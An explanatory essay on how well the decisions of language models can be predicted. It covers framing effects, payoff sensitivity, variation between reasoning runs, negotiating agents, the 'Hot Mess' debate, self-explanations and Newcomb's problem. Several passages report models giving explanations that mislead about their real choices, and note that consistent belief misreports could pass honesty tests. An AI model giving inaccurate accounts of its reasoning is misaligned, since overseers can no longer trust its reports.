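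Another way to check a stated probability is to test whether the model's decision contains information that the probability leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked four models for a probability of illness and, separately, for a diagnosis. If the probability summed up everything the model had gathered about the patient, also knowing the diagnosis wouldn't help predict whether the patient was really ill. Their statistical test found that the diagnosis added information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though often only a little. Including it cut prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

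They also prove that tests of this kind have a limit. A model that passes behaves as if it held the stated belief, but a model that misreports its beliefs consistently enough could pass too. This matters less for predicting a model's choices than for checking its honesty, because someone can still predict the choice from a consistent misreport.

### A threshold, a bet and a pair of costs

The twelve decisions with stated conditions come in four matched sets of three. In one set, all three prompts are equivalent to the rule "act if the event is at least 33.3% likely". The table shows how they apply to a model that assigns a 40% chance to kidney disease.

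| Framing | What the prompt states | Calculation at a belief of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | 40% is above 33.3%, so screen |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2, so accept |
| Costs | Missing the disease costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient | Not screening costs 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and screening costs 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so screen |

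The better choice changes at the same belief in each row. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet breaks even when 2*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/3, and the two costs are equal there too. When the prize or the cost of a miss is *r* instead of 2, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1). The other sets use *r* = 4, 9 and 19, for thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

An ideal model with a belief of 40% acts in all three framings. Another model with the same belief might follow the threshold and the costs correctly but accept the bet only if its belief is at least 45%. It would screen the patient when given the threshold or the costs, but decline the bet. With a belief of 20% or 60%, it would make the same choice in all three framings. The framing changes its choice only when its belief lies between 33.3% and 45%, so how often a predictor needs to know the framing depends on how many cases fall in that range.

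This design combines an invariance test with a directional one. Switching from the threshold framing to the bet framing doesn't change the payoffs, so it shouldn't change the choice. Raising *r* from 2 to 19 within one framing lowers the threshold from 33.3% to 5%, so a model that follows the payoffs should act in more cases. The directional test is stricter than most because it specifies how far the threshold should move as well as which way.

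Smolin and Wilder show the fitted thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra's were closest to the instructed values, followed by Qwen3 32B's and then Gemma 3 4B's. The weaker models' thresholds differed between framings and were often higher for bets. These differences were mostly absent in the strongest model, so it did fairly well on both tests.

A higher threshold for bets isn't necessarily a reaction to form, since, as Smolin and Wilder point out, someone who dislikes losses might reasonably turn down a bet with a small expected gain. Each framing also has only one wording per domain, so the results can't separate an aversion to betting from the effect of that particular text. Because every threshold is 33.3% or lower, no question requires a model to decline to act when the event is more likely than not, so a model that is generally inclined to act would look better on these questions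 than it should.

### Belief shifts and misapplied payoffs

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) cover the missing range, with thresholds from 9% to 91% and eight framings of each decision. They tested six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on 200 cases from 20 domains. They first asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave it the same evidence with the payoffs and asked for both a probability and an action.

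Without written reasoning, a quarter to a half of the models' actions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply, and the larger models were hardly better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the share to 5–8% in three of the larger models, but the smaller ones still made many of these errors. Every answer in Smolin and Wilder's experiment followed written reasoning, so their results may be weak evidence about models that answer without reasoning first.

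The payoffs also changed the stated probabilities, although the evidence hadn't changed. After allowing for random variation, the shift was about 16 to 24 percentage points without written reasoning. Smolin and Wilder's formula can't easily distinguish this from a change in threshold. If offering a bet lowers a model's belief from 40% to 30%, the model will decline the bet just as if it had raised its threshold. Both changes lead to the same predicted choice, but they call for different remedies.

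The researchers then trained the models to keep their original belief and apply the payoffs to it. With written calculations, the three best models got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong in framings they had seen during training. When training left out a whole type of framing, such as everything resembling a bet or trade, two of those three models and one other did worse on that type than they had with a reasoning prompt before training. The models seem to have learned the calculation partly as something tied to particular prompts.

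### When the payoffs don't predict the choice

Models sometimes ignore stated payoffs altogether. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty λ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is at least

λ / (1 + λ),

which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, the models almost never declined, even at the highest penalties. GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67%, yet with penalties of 10 or more its choice matched its own confidence and the payoffs only 26% of the time. A predictor who ignored both and assumed that it would always answer would have done far better.

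Earlier work was more encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts for programming tasks that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. All the models were overconfident, but their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Barkan and colleagues never varied the payoffs and estimated each model's attitude to risk from its choices, which makes a good fit easier. Models may also decline contracts more readily than they leave questions unanswered, since most training and testing rewards answers.

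Models that respond to payoffs can respond by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) told four models the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred diagnosis, then inferred from the models' choices the penalties they acted on. The inferred penalties usually moved toward the stated ones, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort.

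In the same experiment, adding a probability to the prompt made the models less likely to defer, even when it was the model's own earlier estimate. Because stating a model's belief in the prompt can change its decision, it is safer to predict that decision by asking for the belief in a separate conversation.

Framing matters more when a prompt states no payoffs, as in the product-choice experiment and many everyday requests. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 medical, financial, legal and career decisions. One version of each prompt gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of failure, 40%. The models could recommend yes, no or uncertain. Their recommendations differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.6%. When the prompt gave the chance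 of failure instead of success, most changes were from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no.

The rates didn't follow capability closely. GPT-4o mini changed its recommendation most often, at 63.3%, but GPT-5 did so 33.4% of the time, more than the smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini (29.2%). These models had no threshold to apply, and an "uncertain" option gives small shifts more chances to change the answer. In a follow-up with three of the models, putting the probability in a standard form, which removed the difference in wording, cut the rate from 34.2% to 6.7%.

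Training models to calculate may explain much of why their choices are steady when payoffs are explicit. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles. Models trained to reason mostly picked the option with the higher expected payoff and hardly reacted to the order of the options or to whether the prompt described gains or losses, while conversational models reacted strongly to both. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of this difference and that size also contributed. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, but its results agree with Mikaelson and colleagues' explanation that newer models are steadier because they calculate more often.

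### Different reasoning from the same prompt

Even the exact prompt doesn't determine what a model will believe by the time it answers. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, without stating a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

About half the variance in the probabilities a model stated for a given case came from differences in the reasoning text it happened to produce. If a model's answers to one case have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their variance is 100, and the reasoning text accounts for about 50 of that, equivalent to a standard deviation of 7 points. A model whose average belief is 35% could then easily end up on either side of a 33.3% threshold, depending on how its reasoning went early on.

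In a second experiment, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers that followed the same reasoning predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. Answers that followed different reasoning still predicted one another somewhat, so a belief depends partly on the model and the case and partly on the particular run.

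A predictor who must forecast before the model starts to reason can't know which text it will produce, so the best available forecast is a probability, such as a 60% chance that the model will screen the patient. If the setting allows it, reading the reasoning before forecasting the final answer would help. Neither of the two models is among the strongest in the study, and the one-half figure is a share of the variation, so it doesn't show how much the strongest models' beliefs vary in total.

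### The same evidence in every question

The main limit of Smolin and Wilder's method is that it doesn't explain how the context produced the belief it infers from the model's answers. All 16 questions about a patient contain the same profile, word for word. If the profile's layout affects the belief, it will shift all the answers in the same direction, and the inferred belief will include that effect.

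In the first invented model, suppose that *f* is the layout of the patient's profile and that the weighted sum of *m* and *f* sets the model's belief. The layout has three times as much influence as the facts, but it is the same in all 16 questions. A predictor who has seen some of the answers can infer the resulting belief and predict the rest without learning that the belief came mostly from the layout. High predictive accuracy therefore shows that a model's answers about a case are consistent with one another, but not that the model reached its belief by responding to meaning.

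Some evidence suggests that irrelevant context affects stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about the next day's return on a stock, one question at a time, and checked whether the answers were consistent. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of returns, but assigned 0.8167 to the two ranges combined instead of their sum, 0.7833. They measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities.

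Adding a note such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made this model's answers significantly less consistent. The most disruptive notes, which increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold, expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A forecaster might treat those as weak evidence, but a battery level is plainly irrelevant. Without such notes, 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs, so random variation probably didn't cause the inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar tried the notes on only one model, so they don't show whether stronger models are less affected.

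A predictor also can't assume that a model believes what the evidence supports. Bayes' theorem gives the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models don't follow it accurately without reasoning. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites evidence that larger models break other rules of probability less often, which would make their beliefs somewhat easier to anticipate. Smolin and Wilder's predictor avoids this problem by asking the model about the case first, but a predictor who can't query the model has to infer its belief from the context.

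## What a predictor still has to know about the context

If a model responds only to meaning, a predictor can ignore capitals, layout and phrasing. The predictor still has to know which facts the model has, and some of them may be hidden. Suppose a model is buying a used car for a client. The seller sees every offer and message but not the client's instructions, which may set a limit of $5,200 or mention that the client's old car broke down this morning. Either fact should change which offers the model accepts.

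There can also be too many facts for a predictor to learn the effect of every combination. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a client have 1,048,576 possible combinations. If each fact simply adds to or subtracts from the model's leaning, a predictor can learn the 20 effects from a modest number of past choices. That won't work if one fact cancels the effect of another, as when a user loves good coffee but can't afford it. The relevant facts may also be spread through a long history. In the product-choice experiment, cues in earlier shopping questions affected the model's next choice, so a predictor who saw only the last question would have missed their effect.

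### Ninety-one unfamiliar negotiators

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tested how well a predictor can do when much of the context is hidden. AI agents exchanged offers and messages in two kinds of game. In the bargaining games, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and delay can cost them part of it. In the negotiation games, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item, and each may not know what the item is worth to the other. The predictor forecasts whether an agent will accept the current offer and what the agent will offer when it is its turn to propose. The predictor has no access to the agent's instructions, code or private valuation.

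The predictor learned from games among 13 agents, each of which was a different frontier model working from the same instructions. Shapira and colleagues then tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition in December 2025. These all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or a lighter version of it, but the students had given them different prompts, decision rules and fallback rules. The new agents therefore differed mainly in the part of the context that the predictor couldn't see. (They came from 34 teams, so many were versions of the same team's agent.)

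The predictor is a program that fills in missing entries in a table by comparing them with completed rows. Each row describes one decision, using three sets of features:

- The facts of the game, such as the round, the current offer and the earlier offers.
- A numerical summary of the dialogue.
- The internal activity of a small language model, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, as it reads the game and the dialogue.

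Shapira and colleagues call the small model an observer. They ask it what the agent will do, but discard its answer and keep only the activity in its later layers. The completed rows include up to 3,000 decisions by the original 13 agents, plus the decisions that the agent being predicted made in up to 16 earlier games.

They compared this method with showing Gemini 2.5 Flash the same earlier games and asking it directly what the agent would do. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is guessing) for predicting whether the agent accepts or rejects an offer after 16 games.

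| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Table with game facts and dialogue summary | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Same table plus the best observer's activity | 0.831 | 0.852 |

The comparison with Gemini is uneven, because Gemini was given only the agent's own games, while the table also held thousands of decisions by other agents. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, in which the observer adds 4 to 5 points. This gain doesn't show that the agents' words matter, since the observer's input also included the offers. With one of the observers, removing the dialogue summary hardly changed the results, but removing the game facts cut the AUROC for negotiation from 0.826 to 0.615. The stated prices were by far the most useful part of the context in those games.

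A few of an agent's earlier games could partly make up for its hidden instructions. In bargaining, the best AUROC rose from 0.67 with no earlier games to 0.83 with 16. In negotiation, it was already about 0.81 with none, so there was less to learn about the individual agent.

The observer improved predictions of the next offer's size in bargaining, reducing the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473, or 14%. It brought no clear gain in negotiation, because the game facts and the dialogue summary already predicted the next price well. Even with 16 games as examples, Gemini's forecasts of bargaining offers were typically worse than guessing the average offer every time.

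### When the environment changes

Sixteen earlier games help because the next game is much like them. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out what a predictor can prove about an agent's behavior in one environment from its behavior in another. They assume that the agent has some internal model of how its world works, always takes the action it expects to turn out best, and has learned the true effects of its actions in the environment where the predictor watches it.

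Their simplest example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, but neither the system nor the predictor can tell which type a patient is. Types 1 and 4 have good blood pressure. The hospital then considers using the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments work for each type and the drug's effects according to two possible internal models.

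| Patient type | Without the drug | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good blood pressure) | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | A | B | A |
| 4 (good blood pressure) | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Neither | B | A |
| Success rate of A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate of B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Without the drug, both internal models imply the same results, and a system with either one would choose B, so watching it treat these patients would never reveal which model it has. With the drug, a system with the first model still chooses B, but a system with the second switches to A. The models agree about types 1 and 4, who have good blood pressure even without the drug, but disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has ever seen with good blood pressure.

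Past behavior still narrows the possibilities. Among the 40% of patients who already have good blood pressure, B works for both types and A for only one, so B leads by 20 percentage points across all patients. The other 60% could add up to 60 points to that lead or subtract up to 60, so the system may believe that B is anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better. A predictor could rule out A only if B's known lead were larger than the share of patients for whom the drug's effect is unknown. A predictor can therefore be more confident when the new situation was already common in the old environment.

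The range can narrow further if the predictor has watched the agent in several environments, or knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. It widens under weaker assumptions. For example, if the system's probabilities for the original environment may be off by up to 10 points in total, B's believed lead could be anywhere from −55 to +88 points. If the predictor and the system know that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, past behavior rules out nothing.

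This is a worst-case result, because it counts every internal model that fits the evidence, however odd. A predictor who has seen many similar agents can treat some internal models as more likely than others, much as Shapira and colleagues' program used the 13 original agents. If the predictor can also ask the agent how likely a good outcome is in the new case, as Smolin and Wilder did with their cases, the answer provides evidence that past behavior alone can't. The proof matters most when the predictor can't question the agent, for instance because it belongs to another company.

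### Repeated errors and random errors

Even a predictor with the full context can fail if the model answers differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's error is of this kind. They ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the error that comes from its answers differing between runs. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are random.

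The measure is easiest to follow for programming tasks, where software tests check whether the model's code works. If the code passes a test in a share *p* of runs, the study's formulas give

error = 1 − *p*, bias² = (1 − *p*)², variance = *p*(1 − *p*),

so error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*.

Error-incoherence over several tests is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. Imagine two models that each fail 10% of the time on a set of ten tests. One always fails the same test and passes the rest, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other fails each test in one run out of ten, so its error-incoherence is 90%. Someone who has watched the first model can forecast every result. For the second, the best forecast is a pass every time, which is right 90% of the time.

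Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 series on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because harder questions usually call for longer reasoning, the researchers also split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, with the variance falling in inverse proportion to the number averaged.

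The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Separately, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models (up to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

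RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the study uses "incoherence" in an unusual sense and so provides little evidence about whether future AI will pursue harmful goals consistently. Under the study's measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while an almost flawless model can be highly incoherent if its few errors are random. He also argues that in most of the experiments the larger models were at least as coherent as the smaller ones.

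The formula for programming tests supports the first objection. If a model goes from passing a test 30% of the time to 90%, its error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, triples. But the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.09, so the model's results become easier to forecast. This effect could explain some of the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions, where the larger Qwen3 models improved fastest. A predictor should therefore look at the variance rather than its share of the error. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits their results better than the emphasis on larger models being more incoherent.

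The finding on reasoning length is stronger, but *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for it. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for more of them. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers in any model, because of the questions themselves. This explanation matters less for prediction than for claims about what reasoning does to a model, since long reasoning would be a warning sign of an unstable answer either way. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

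Variance between runs is also different from sensitivity to wording. A model that always answers yes to one wording of a question and no to another is very sensitive to wording, but its answers to each wording don't vary between runs. Hägele and colleagues' measure doesn't cleanly separate the two. On the safety questions, they sent the same prompt 30 times, so the variance comes from randomness alone. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they generally used ten different sets of worked examples, with three runs of each, so the variance also includes the effect of changing the examples.

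Suppose a model is tested with ten sets of examples, and is right 90% of the time with five of them and 10% of the time with the other five. Overall it is right half the time, which gives a variance of 0.25. Randomness within each set accounts for 0.09 of this (0.9 × 0.1), and the difference between sets accounts for the other 0.16 (0.4²). The measured variance is the same whether or not a predictor knows which examples the model saw, but a predictor who knows can be right 90% of the time, compared with half the time for one who doesn't.

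### Explanations as a guide to the next answer

A predictor that can't tell which facts matter to a model could ask the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help predict its answers. They gave 18 models short profiles and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, along with some moral dilemmas. Each model explained its answer. A second model then saw a case that differed in at most two details and predicted the first model's answer to it, with and without the explanation.

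Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation brings:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6/20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The gain increased steadily with size in Qwen3 and tended to increase in Gemma 3, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

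Randomness explains only part of the remaining error. Mayne and colleagues calculated how well a predictor could do if it knew each model's most common answer to every case. The gain would be 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% from the models' explanations.

The explanations could also mislead. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A predictor that relied on the explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again. The average gain was 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

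Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used a harder test and got a less encouraging result. They looked for unexpected behavior in models' responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B was asked to describe a function that produces random numbers, with inputs named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Renaming the inputs doesn't change what the function does, so this is spurious prompt sensitivity, although the old names do suggest the wrong answer. A predictor who knew what the code did but not the names of its inputs would have had no reason to expect the error.

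Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would change the behavior. Its accuracy did not improve when it could use any of three tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. These descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior but almost never stated that one caused the other. They corrected some of Opus's forecasts but misled it on others. Karvonen and colleagues also used the results of the edits to train models to explain their behavior. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

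The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested tools that read a model's internal activity, while Mayne and colleagues tested the models' own explanations. Mayne and colleagues' cases also consist of a few listed facts, such as a patient's age and cholesterol, so an explanation can help just by identifying which facts mattered. Karvonen and colleagues chose behavior because it was unexpected, and its cause could be a single phrase or the name of an input. The edits that had no effect were also hard to rule out, because the researchers' software had selected each one as promising enough to test. Karvonen and colleagues' main predictor was also stronger than the five that Mayne and colleagues used, so it may already have inferred from the transcript much of what an explanation could add. Testing both sets of cases with the same predictors would show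 how much the difference in predictors matters.

The studies also disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behavior and each other's. After training, each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. The advantage of self-knowledge was small in the first study and absent in the second, which suggests that most of what a model can report about its own choices is also available to a careful outsider.

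In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with both people and models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. Explanations are therefore useful when a choice depends on a few stated facts. When a model behaves oddly in a long conversation, a predictor with access to it would do better to edit the prompt and rerun the model.

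### A predictor the model knows about

So far the model has chosen as if nobody were forecasting its choice. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, the agent knows about the predictor. A transparent box holds $1,000, and the agent may take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both.

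Evidential decision theory tells the agent to choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability *q*, whichever choice the agent makes. The expected winnings are then

one box: *q* × $1,000,000

both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000.

Taking one box is better when

*q* × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000

2*q* × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000

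*q* > 0.5005.

The predictor therefore only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. At 90% accuracy, taking one box yields $900,000 on average and taking both yields $101,000. The threshold is so low because the large prize is 1,000 times the small one. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the threshold would be 55%.

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They say the agent should count only what its choice can bring about, and the choice can't change what is already in the box. If the chance that the box is full is *r*, taking one box yields an average of *r* × $1,000,000, and taking both yields $1,000 more, whatever *r* is. They accept that people who take one box usually end up richer when the predictor is good, but say this is because the predictor rewarded them for being the kind of person who takes one box.

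The assumption that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices matters, especially for a language model whose reasoning varies between runs. Suppose that a model takes one box in 80% of runs, and that the predictor can't foresee the choice in any single run. Its best forecast is always "one box", so it always fills the opaque box. It is right 80% of the time, well above the threshold, yet runs that take both boxes win $1,001,000 and runs that take one win $1,000,000. Evidential reasoning favors taking one box only if the opaque box is full more often when the agent takes one box than when it takes both, by more than 0.1 percentage points. Here the box is always full, so there is no difference. A model that didn't know its own tendencies could still treat its choice as evidence of them, and so of what the predictor had forecast.

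In Newcomb's problem, telling a model about the predictor gives it meaningful context. If a coin toss had decided whether to fill the opaque box, both evidential and causal decision theory would recommend taking both boxes. With a good predictor, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, while causal decision theory still recommends two. Whether mentioning the predictor should change the model's answer therefore depends on which theory is right, and separating wording from meaning can't settle that. The predictor also has to include itself in the context. If it tested the model on a version of the problem that didn't mention a predictor, it might forecast two boxes for a model that would take one.

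Models differ in how they respond. *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) tested models from several companies on two kinds of question about such problems: those with answers all decision theorists would accept, and those on which decision theorists disagree. The models' attitudes varied considerably, but models that did better on the first kind tended to favor evidential decision theory on the second. Their attitudes were also consistent across different types of question, which should make them easier to forecast from a few earlier answers. These models are now old, though, and the comparison doesn't show that greater ability caused the preference, since developers also train their models on different data. A model's opinion about a hypothetical case may also differ from what it would do with real money at stake.

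Prediction gets harder still if the predictor announces its forecast before the model chooses. A model that always does the opposite would make every announced yes-or-no forecast wrong. A forecast given as a probability can be right even if announcing it affects the model's choice. Suppose that announcing a probability *a* that the model will take one box makes the actual probability 0.8 − 0.6*a*. Announcing 80% would make the actual probability 32%, but announcing 50% would make it exactly 50%. To find that figure, the predictor has to know how the model reacts to forecasts as well as what the model would do without one.
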